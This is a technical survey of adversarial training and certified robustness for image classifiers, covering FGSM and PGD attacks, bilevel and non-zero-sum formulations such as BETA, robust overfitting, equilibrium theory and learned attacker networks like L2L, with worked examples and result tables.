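# Adversarial training with learned or adaptive attacks, and the certification of robustness

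## Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the best-studied case, an attacker takes a photograph that a neural network labels correctly and changes each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network then gives the photograph a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others with a different architecture or different training data.

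The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples while the network trains and teaches it to label them correctly. A fixed algorithm usually generates the examples, but some researchers have replaced it with a learned procedure. Others, instead of generating attacks, have tried to prove that a classifier resists all of them. Comparing these approaches requires specifying exactly what the attacker may do and how to measure the result.

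### What the attacker may do

The perturbation set is the set of changes that the attacker may make to an input. Most image research uses the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount ε. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually set ε to 8/255, which lets each number shift by up to 8 levels on the usual 256-level scale, or about 3% of the range. For MNIST, an older and easier collection of handwritten digits, the common choice is 0.3.

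ε has to stay modest, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any image into a uniform grey square, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The ball is also a convention and a poor model of human sight. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls it a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". A slightly rotated photograph looks the same to a person but usually lies far outside the ball.

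Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker has to query the network with chosen inputs, or build adversarial examples against a substitute network and hope that they transfer to the target. White-box attacks can be considerably stronger. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to be robust classified 50.0% of test images correctly under a white-box attack, and 64.2% when the same attack used an independently trained copy of the network.

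### Two standard attacks

Both standard white-box attacks use the loss L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x with correct label y. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while the attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

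Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel's value increases. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, moving every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the input, this would raise it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and no permitted change could raise it more.

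Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε to the nearest permitted value. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, even though the attack increases the loss, because it descends on the negative of the loss. Attackers often run PGD several times, each from a different random point in the ball.

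### Training against an attack

Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on FGSM examples, minimising the average of the losses on each clean image and its altered version. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size still got 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples wrong, so the benefit came from searching for a harmful change.

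Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its usual mathematical form. With S for the perturbation set, adversarial training should find the parameters θ that

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The maximisation inside the brackets, called the inner problem, searches for the change to an image that most increases the current network's loss. The minimisation, called the outer problem, is ordinary training on the changed images that this search finds. If the worst-case loss is close to zero, no permitted change can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses.

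The training loop follows from the formula. The developer draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered images, updates θ, and repeats. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact worst-case input, because a step that lowers the loss at that input then also lowers the worst-case loss. Real networks meet neither condition, since their loss has kinks and attacks on them find only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

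Adversarial training can fail when the inner search finds poor perturbations. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, note that an update computed at the wrong perturbation may point away from the direction computed at the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues saw a version of this failure in practice when networks trained on FGSM examples at larger values of ε overfitted to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

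Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps at ε = 8/255, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network was the same throughout, so the drop from 56.1% to 45.8% is due only to the strength of the attack.

### A linear classifier by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner problem can be solved exactly. For example, a classifier with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) chooses the positive class whenever the score w·x is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which belongs to the positive class, has a score of 1 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. This is the margin, or how far the score is on the correct side of zero.

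Suppose the attacker may change each of the three numbers by at most ε. The first term of the score can then fall by at most 2ε, the second by ε and the third by 0.5ε. The margin can therefore fall by at most 3.5ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM computes the change (−ε, +ε, −ε), which lowers the margin by exactly 3.5ε.

With ε = 0.1 the margin falls by 0.35, to 0.25, and the classifier is still right. With ε = 0.2 it falls by 0.7, to −0.1, and the classifier is wrong. The prediction changes at ε = 0.6/3.5, or about 0.17. Below that value we can prove from the sum of the weights that no adversarial example exists, and above it FGSM produces one, so either the proof or the attack settles the question for every ε.

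The same arithmetic explains how tiny changes can have large effects, because the possible fall in the margin grows with the number of inputs while ε stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.1, a change of 8/255 per input can move the score by about 9.6. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25.

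### Why attack and proof come apart in deep networks

Most deep image classifiers contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is linear within small regions of the input space, but its effective weights change from one region to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for FGSM to work, and it often does. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions, and that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The gradient at the clean image therefore doesn't describe the network in the region where the FGSM image lies.

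FGSM and PGD can miss an adversarial example when the gradient is zero at their starting point. Suppose a network with a single input x has the score 0.6 − 20 · max(0, x − 0.15), the clean input is x = 0, and ε = 0.2. The score is flat around x = 0, so neither attack moves from there. Yet at x = 0.2 the score is −0.4, so an adversarial example exists. PGD from a random start would find it about one time in eight, when the start falls beyond 0.15. Restarts help, but in 3,072 dimensions no feasible number of them can search the whole region. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, but conceded that isolated points with much higher loss might still exist.

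Unlike attacks, which can overestimate a network's robustness, proofs can underestimate it. Exact verification of a ReLU network is computationally hard, so practical methods calculate a region that contains every output the network can produce and also some that it cannot. For example, if a classifier's score is 0.5 + h₁ − h₂ and the hidden units h₁ and h₂ always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, the true score is always 0.5. A method that bounds each unit separately has to allow for h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1, which gives a lower bound of −0.5. Because this bound is negative, the method cannot prove that the classifier is robust, even though it is.

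### Three accuracies and one inequality

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines clean accuracy as the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy as the share that it labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Robust accuracy is what one wants to know, and for networks of useful size nobody can usually compute it. Two measurable quantities enclose it. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after some named attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label and a verification method proves that no permitted change alters that label. Hence

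certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The inequality holds because no attack can break an image that has a valid proof, and any image that an attack has broken is not robust. All three figures must refer to the same classifier, test images and perturbation set; a certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 gives no bound at 8/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) uses the inequality to check its own proofs, since an accuracy under attack below the certified figure would reveal a mistake. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also reports certified accuracy next to accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is the field's common test.

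A network's true robust accuracy lies between the lower bound that has been proved and the accuracy measured under attack, so a smaller gap gives a more precise estimate. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on an MNIST network whose developers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. They measured 93.96%, which is less than a percentage point above the proved bound. For the released version of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, they measured 44.04%, compared with the published 47.04%. That network has no proved lower bound, so the attacks show only that its robust accuracy is somewhere between zero and 44.04%.

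### What can replace the fixed attack

PGD with constant settings applies one hand-written formula to every image throughout training. Researchers have changed three separate parts of this arrangement.

One option is to train a second neural network, which Jiang and colleagues call the attacker, to output the perturbation. It receives the image, with or without the gradient of the loss, and its last layer scales the output so that no pixel changes by more than ε. The attacker is trained to raise the classifier's loss while the classifier is trained to lower it. PGD runs a new search for each image, whereas a single attacker network generates the perturbations for all images and can learn any structure they share.

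Another option is to keep PGD and learn its attack strategy, meaning the step size, the number of steps and the maximum perturbation. Attacks for testing can also be chosen automatically. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a search procedure that selects and combines existing attacks, which the designers of AutoAttack did by hand.

The attacker's objective can change as well. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) show that even an attacker who perfectly maximises the cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. Suppose there are ten classes and two permitted changes to the input. After the first change, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of about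 2.2. After the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only about 0.7, so an attacker who maximises the loss picks the first change. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive exactly when the network errs. The classifier still minimises the cross-entropy, so training becomes a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the objective depends on the solution of a second problem with a different objective.

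One can combine these changes, for instance by training an attacker network on the margin. The classifier still needs independent testing, because its score against the attacker it trained with measures only its accuracy under that one attack.

### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory describes what training would achieve if the attacker solved the inner maximization problem exactly or nearly exactly, and it applies to real networks only as far as its assumptions hold for them. Controlled experiments vary the attacker while keeping the network and data fixed. They can show that a gain comes from the learned component, but they measure accuracy only under the attacks tested, and the gain may disappear under a stronger attack. Shared benchmarks run the same attacks on every model, so the resulting upper bounds on robust accuracy are comparable, though not necessarily tight.

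Most reports of broken defences come from adaptive attacks, which a researcher designs against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. A successful attack proves that the reported robustness was too high, but an attack may also fail only because the researcher missed something. Deployed language models are harder to assess because an attacker may write almost any text, so there is no small set of permitted changes to search. Attack success rates for these models reflect only the attackers who tried. Only a formal proof gives a lower bound on robustness, and that bound covers only the stated set of perturbations. For example, a classifier certified on a photograph for pixel changes of up to 8/255 may still misclassify it after a rotation of a few degrees.

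## The theory of adversarial training as a minimax, bilevel or two-player problem

Most theorems about adversarial training assume a perfect attack, so much of the theory concerns how much of their guarantees still holds when the attack is approximate.

### Separate losses for attack and training

The minimax formula uses one loss for both sides. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write the problem in a more general bilevel form, which has one loss for training and another for the attack:

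minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of L_train(θ, x + δ\*(θ), y),

where δ\*(θ) maximises L_attack(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S

If the two losses are the same function, this is the minimax problem again. The notation δ\*(θ) is a reminder that the best attack depends on the weights. A change in the weights therefore affects the training loss in two ways: the network responds differently to the perturbed image, and the attacker's best perturbation shifts. By the chain rule, the full gradient for one image is

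∇θ L_train + (dδ\*/dθ)ᵀ ∇δ L_train

The second part is the implicit term. Calculating it exactly requires second derivatives of the attack loss and a matrix inversion. Ordinary adversarial training leaves it out because it treats the perturbation as a constant during the weight update.

Leaving out the implicit term is correct if the attack finds the exact maximum and uses the same loss as training, because each pixel then contributes nothing to the term. If a pixel's worst value lies strictly inside the permitted range, the loss is at a peak there, so its slope is zero and a small shift in the value makes no difference. If the worst value lies at the edge of the range, the slope may be large, but a small change in the weights normally leaves the value at the edge, so there is no shift.

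For example, suppose the loss for a one-pixel input is θδ − δ²/2, with the perturbation δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.6, the worst perturbation is δ = 0.6, where the slope in δ is zero. The worst-case loss is θ²/2, whose derivative at this point is 0.6. Differentiating the original loss with respect to θ, with δ held at 0.6, also gives 0.6. At θ = 2, the worst perturbation is at the limit, δ = 1, and stays there when θ changes slightly.

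Now suppose the attack gets only halfway and returns δ = θ/2. At θ = 0.6, holding δ fixed gives a gradient of 0.3. The implicit term adds 0.15, for a total of 0.45, which is the correct gradient of the loss under the halfway attack. The gradient of the true worst-case loss is still 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues state that the limits on δ generally prevent the implicit term from vanishing, even when the objectives are opposed. But their optimality conditions imply the pixel-by-pixel cancellation above, so the statement is true only of attacks that don't exactly maximise the training loss. Their algorithm, Fast-BAT, uses such an attack, which solves a linearised version of the inner problem, so there is a reason to keep the term.

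### What an approximate attack loses

The loss at any perturbation an attack returns is at most the worst-case loss. Training on an approximate attack therefore reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, which may not fall itself. This applies both to PGD and to an attacker network, which can produce only the perturbations its weights can express.

A wrong perturbation can also lead to a zero update. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives such a case, along with a general version of Danskin's theorem for losses with kinks, which requires at least one optimal perturbation to obtain a valid gradient. A simple example is the loss θδ with δ between 0 and 1. At θ = 1, the worst case is δ = 1, where the loss and its gradient with respect to θ are both 1. If the attack returns δ = 0 instead, the gradient is 0 and training stops with the worst-case loss still at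 1.

Mądry and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for this situation. If the attack finds the worst perturbation within some smaller set, the theorem applies to that set alone. When that perturbation is an adversarial example, the update lowers the loss on it, which they count as progress towards a robust model. But the loss can still rise elsewhere in the ball. In practice, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes, PGD training seems to give good robustness, at least in tests against the kind of perturbation used in training.

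### Danskin's theorem and tied worst cases

Even an exact attack on a smooth loss doesn't quite justify the standard update. Danskin's theorem concerns the worst-case loss f(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y). It requires S to be closed and bounded, and L to have a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ. The slope of f in a direction d is then

max over δ in S\*(θ) of d · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

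where S\*(θ) contains every perturbation that attains the worst-case loss. If only one perturbation does, f has an ordinary gradient, which equals the gradient of L at that perturbation. If several tie, the slope depends on all of them.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger corollary that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, unless it is zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss f falls. Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a small counterexample in his lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023). Let the loss be θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a step along the negative gradient moves θ below 0 and raises |θ|.

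In that example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have helped. With two weights, the update can raise the worst-case loss even when another direction would lower it. Suppose two perturbations tie for the worst loss, the loss is linear in the weights, and the gradients are (3, 1) at one perturbation and (−2, 1) at the other. Moving in the direction (0, −1) lowers both losses. But a step of size t against (3, 1) lowers the first loss by 10t and raises the second by 5t, so the worst-case loss rises by 5t however small t is. A step against (−2, 1) also raises it by 5t.

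Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), combines gradients from several adversarial examples. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), it searches for the non-negative weights, summing to one, that make the combined gradient best approximate the steepest descent direction. In the two-weight example, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 combine the two gradients into (0, 1), and the opposite of that vector is a descent direction.

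Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near ties can cause the same problem at realistic step sizes. If the first perturbation's loss is 0.01 higher than the second's, the step against (3, 1) lowers the worst-case loss at first, but beyond t = 0.002 the second loss exceeds the worst-case loss before the step. Near ties also seem to be common. In a talk on the paper by Robey and colleagues, Cevher showed that PGD-style searches from different starting points on one image end at perturbations that are far apart and whose losses cluster well above the clean loss.

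How much this matters for real training is unclear. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and was more stable, for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a standard rescaling of values inside a network). PGD still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which are much more common, and they say that current theory can't explain why. Cevher tells his students that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice. A partial reason is that in convex optimisation, a sufficiently small step can raise the loss and still bring the weights closer to the minimum. But the losses of deep networks are not convex, so this is only an analogy.

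### Why the attacker may need a different loss

Tied and approximate maximisers make the minimax problem harder to solve. Robey and colleagues object to the formulation itself, at least in its usual version, which uses the cross-entropy. Their argument starts from the classification error, which is 1 when the network misclassifies an image and 0 when it doesn't. The gradient of this error is zero almost everywhere, so gradient methods need a smooth substitute.

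For the classifier, an upper bound on the error is a good substitute for the error itself. The network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, which makes the cross-entropy at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore never below the error, and if training pushes it below 1 on an image, the error on that image is 0.

The attacker's goal is to make the error 1, but raising an upper bound on the error doesn't ensure this, which is why the attacker in the earlier ten-class example passes over a misclassification. The range of losses that can occur with or without an error grows with the number of classes, K. A prediction can be correct when the correct class has a probability barely above 1/K, so the loss can approach ln K without an error. An error can have a loss as low as 0.69. With ten classes, any loss between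 0.69 and 2.30 is therefore compatible with either outcome. With 1,000 classes the range extends to 6.9, and with two classes it disappears.

Robey and colleagues remove this ambiguity by having the attacker maximise a margin instead, defined as a wrong class's score minus the correct class's. They prove that if the largest margin over all wrong classes and permitted perturbations is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and that otherwise no adversarial example exists (leaving exact ties aside). The margin is differentiable wherever the network is, so the attacker can use gradients without changing the problem. The classifier still minimises the cross-entropy, so one side's gain is no longer the other's loss, and the game is non-zero-sum.

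The same failure can occur with a linear classifier. In an example from the paper's appendix, an input (x₁, x₂) has the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for three classes. The clean input is (0, −1), which scores 1 for the correct first class and 0 for the other two. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8. Maximising the cross-entropy moves it straight up to (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. Maximising the margin moves it diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43), where the third class scores 0.57 and the first only 0.43. The prediction is now wrong, although the cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.97 at the other point. The example depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If the attacker could change each coordinate by up to 0.8 independently, as in an ℓ∞ ball, maximising the cross-entropy would also find an error.

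Using the cross-entropy for both sides still gives a guarantee on robustness if the attacker is exact, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it voids all such guarantees. The worst-case cross-entropy is at least as high as the cross-entropy at any perturbation that causes an error, so after division by ln 2 it is an upper bound on the worst-case error. The bilevel version gives a bound that is never looser and often tighter, because it uses the cross-entropy at the margin attacker's perturbation instead of its maximum over the ball. In the ten-class example, the minimax objective assigns the image a loss of 2.2 and the bilevel objective 0.7. Minimax training then works to reduce the loss at a perturbation that the classifier already classifies correctly. This could well make training less effective, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

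### BETA and its cost

BETA, short for "best targeted attack", turns the margin argument into an algorithm. It starts a separate perturbation for each wrong class and takes repeated gradient steps to raise that class's margin, projecting back into the ball after each step. It then returns the perturbation with the largest margin. BETA adversarial training (BETA-AT) updates the classifier to reduce the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

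With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, so ten steps need about 90 gradient computations instead of 10. The searches can run in parallel, but the amount of work still grows with the number of classes. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that BETA-AT uses far more resources than PGD training.

BETA-AT also omits the implicit term, even though its attack and training losses differ. The term vanishes for pixels at the edge of their range, because those pixels don't shift. For pixels inside the range, the margin has zero slope but the cross-entropy generally doesn't, so the term generally remains. BETA-AT therefore solves the bilevel problem only approximately, even if every search succeeds.

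A smoothed variant trains on all nine perturbations instead of only one, weighting each in proportion to exp(μM), where M is its margin and μ a constant. The smoothed quantity (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM) is an upper bound on the largest margin, not the lower bound that Robey and colleagues claim when they justify the smoothing. For example, when μ = 1, nine margins of −0.1 give about 2.1, even though none of them means an error. The variant still searches for each perturbation by maximising its own margin, so the mistake affects the justification but not the attack.

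### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, a network's accuracy on attacked test images peaks shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attribute this to using the wrong loss for the attacker. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested two saved versions of the network, the one that performed best on held-out validation images and the last one.

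The table gives their results as percentages of test images classified correctly, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training with modified losses. APGD, which AutoAttack uses, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Under PGD, 10 steps | Under BETA, 10 steps | Under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
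| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 / 83.21 | 46.74 / 39.90 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.85 / 42.31 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 / 77.20 | 49.08 / 41.12 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.67 / 45.39 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.96 / 48.67 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

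Under ten-step PGD, the PGD-trained network drops by almost seven points between the two checkpoints and the BETA-AT network by 0.28. The drop is smaller under APGD. APGD is normally the stronger attack, yet the last PGD-trained checkpoint scores 42.62% under APGD and only 39.90% under plain PGD, which Robey and colleagues don't explain. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is sensible to use the lowest figure they report for each checkpoint, including those from a 40-step PGD attack. By this measure, the PGD-trained network still shows clear robust overfitting, falling from 43.64% to 39.45%, while the ten-step BETA-AT network shows almost none, falling from 44.32% to 44.12%.

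Most of the advantage disappears if the developer keeps the best checkpoint. On the lowest figures, ten-step BETA-AT leads PGD training by 0.7 points, but the table doesn't include the spread across repeated runs, which is needed to judge a gap of that size. BETA-AT still has somewhat higher clean accuracy, at 85.37% compared with 83.71%.

The experiment also doesn't establish what causes robust overfitting. BETA-AT changes the attacker's loss, but it also runs nine searches per image instead of one. The reported comparisons don't include PGD training with nine random starts, which would separate the two effects. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) instead attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between the two players. In this explanation, after the learning rate drops, the classifier memorises non-robust features, which are patterns that help on the training images but are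 easy for an attacker to alter. If so, a stronger attacker might reduce robust overfitting regardless of which loss it maximised.

The margin objective works well for testing trained classifiers. Robey and colleagues ran BETA with 30 steps and one start per class on nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 networks. The networks' accuracies under BETA were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, which used 100 steps and five restarts and took about five times as long on average. But they also ran APGD-T, the part of AutoAttack that targets wrong classes one at a time, with the same 30 steps and a single restart. It matched BETA on one network and was slightly stronger on the other eight. The close agreement between BETA and AutoAttack is therefore evidence for attacking wrong classes separately, which AutoAttack already did, more than for BETA in particular.

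### Whether the two players settle

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) examines a zero-sum game between an attacker and a linear classifier, on data with both robust and non-robust features. The game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which is provably robust. But if the players take turns making the best response to each other's last move, play may never converge.

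This can happen with a single non-robust feature. Suppose the feature equals +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.2. If the classifier gives it a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.2 for the first class and adds 0.2 for the second, which reverses the signs. A classifier refitted to the altered data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then pushes the values apart, to +0.3 and −0.3, so the next classifier gives it a positive weight again and the cycle repeats. At equilibrium, the attacker shifts both values to 0, which makes the feature uninformative, and the classifier gives it zero weight.

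The cycle depends on the classifier refitting completely after each attack, whereas PGD training takes one small gradient step. If the loss in this example is linear in the weight w, the worst-case loss is 0.2|w| − 0.1w, with its minimum at w = 0. Small steps bring w close to zero, where it oscillates by an amount that shrinks with the learning rate. The result in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* is therefore a warning about alternating best responses and does not predict that deep network training will cycle. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* similarly notes that the equilibrium theory published up to 2023 covered only toy models, such as linear classifiers with Gaussian features. Convergence results did exist for at least one other modified game, in which the attacker maximises a "reflected" cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues cite work by Mianjy and Arora that gives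 guarantees for this game on two-class problems.

Outside such simple games, a stable pair of fixed strategies may not exist, but randomisation can help. For example, suppose one perturbation fools only classifier A and another fools only classifier B. A developer who commits to either classifier loses every time, because the attacker picks the matching perturbation. A developer who tosses a coin to choose the classifier for each input loses half the time, whatever the attacker does. If the attacker commits first to tossing a coin between the perturbations, the developer still loses half the time, so moving second no longer brings an advantage.

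*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves a general version of this. When both players may randomise, and under a technical assumption, the attacker's and the classifier's problems have the same value. For any chosen small amount, there is then a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than that amount by deviating. An exact equilibrium exists if some randomised classifier attains the lowest possible risk. The theorem proves that such strategies exist but does not show how to find them for a deep network. The benefit of randomising also depends on keeping the random choice of classifier secret. An attacker who learns which classifier will handle the input before choosing the perturbation faces an ordinary deterministic classifier and, in the two-classifier example, always wins.

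## Training experiments with a neural network as the attacker

Attacker networks replace PGD's separate search for each image. The earliest were based on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. To attack a classifier, the generator receives a real image, outputs a perturbation, and learns to raise the classifier's loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reviews several such attacks, along with others that generate a whole adversarial image rather than a perturbation. According to Jiang and colleagues, the early GAN-based defences withstood only simple attacks such as FGSM on simple data such as MNIST, and failed against PGD on harder images. They attribute this to the generator's input, which contains the image but no information about the current classifier. Their method,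 L2L (for "learning to learn"), adds that information.

### How L2L trains its attacker

L2L trains the classifier, with parameters θ, and the attacker g, with parameters φ, in opposite directions on the same quantity, the average over the training images of

L(θ, x + g(φ, input), y)

Jiang and colleagues tested three attackers, which differ in what they receive as input:

- The naive attacker receives only the image.
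- The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the loss at that image, so it has six numbers per pixel instead of three.
- The two-step attacker runs the gradient attacker twice with the same weights. It recomputes the gradient at the perturbed image before the second run, adds the two outputs and projects the sum back into the ball.

The attacker is a small convolutional network whose last layer outputs a change for each colour value in the image. To keep each change within ε, the layer applies tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by ε. With ε at 8 levels out of 255, a raw output of 0.5 becomes a change of 3.7 levels and a raw output of 3 becomes 7.96. Unlike FGSM, the attacker can also make changes smaller than ε.

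Training with the gradient attacker takes three forward passes per batch. The clean images go through the classifier, and backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel. The images and gradients then go through the attacker, which outputs the perturbations. Finally, the perturbed images go through the classifier to give the adversarial loss, which determines the updates to both networks. Constructing the attack takes one gradient per image, compared with ten for ten-step PGD.

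### Results with the three attackers

Jiang and colleagues trained a 34-layer wide residual network, WRN-34-10, for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. They tested it with PGD at ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, whose objective is a margin between class scores instead of the cross-entropy. They repeated each L2L experiment five times and reported the worst run. The table gives the training time and the percentages of test images classified correctly. The accuracies in the PGD row come from Mądry and colleagues.

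| Attacker in training | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | C&W | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (quoted) | 87.30 | 47.04 | – | – | 1,311 |
| Naive | 94.53 | 0.01 | – | – | 294 |
| Gradient | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 | 53.50 | 618 |
| Two-step | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 | 57.07 | 805 |

The two attackers that receive gradients appear to give more robust classifiers than PGD in 47% and 61% of PGD's training time. Ordinary training without any attack took 107 seconds per epoch.

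The trained attackers are also strong attacks on the classifiers they trained with, and they take far fewer steps than PGD. The gradient attacker computes only one gradient, but it reduced its classifier's accuracy to 49.68%, below the 51.17% left by 20 steps of PGD. The two-step attacker reduced its classifier's accuracy to 52.71%, close to the 52.12% left by 100 PGD steps. Twenty PGD steps also understated the vulnerability of the classifier trained with the gradient attacker, whose accuracy fell by another 3.45 points between 20 and 100 steps.

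The results depend heavily on the attacker's architecture. Jiang and colleagues also tried a slimmer network that processes the image at reduced resolution, which cut the time per epoch from about 620 to 480 seconds. With this network, the two-step version's accuracy under 20-step PGD dropped from 54.32% to 46.12%, and its clean accuracy fell by ten points to 75.36%. The gradient version's accuracy rose slightly under PGD, to 53.02%, but was only 42.72% under C&W. Using two steps therefore does not always work better than using one, and testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robustness of the slim gradient version.

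### Why the naive attacker fails

The classifier trained against the naive attacker is as accurate on clean images as one trained without attacks, and almost as easy to fool. Jiang and colleagues report that training is very unstable when the attacker doesn't receive the gradient.

A one-input example shows why it helps to give the attacker the gradient. Suppose the classifier's score is w·x and the image belongs to the positive class. The worst perturbation is −ε if w is positive and +ε if w is negative. The gradient of the loss has the opposite sign to w, so an attacker that has learned to move in the direction of the gradient chooses the correct direction in both cases. An attacker that receives only x has to store the direction in its weights. When w changes sign, its perturbation helps the classifier until further training corrects the attacker.

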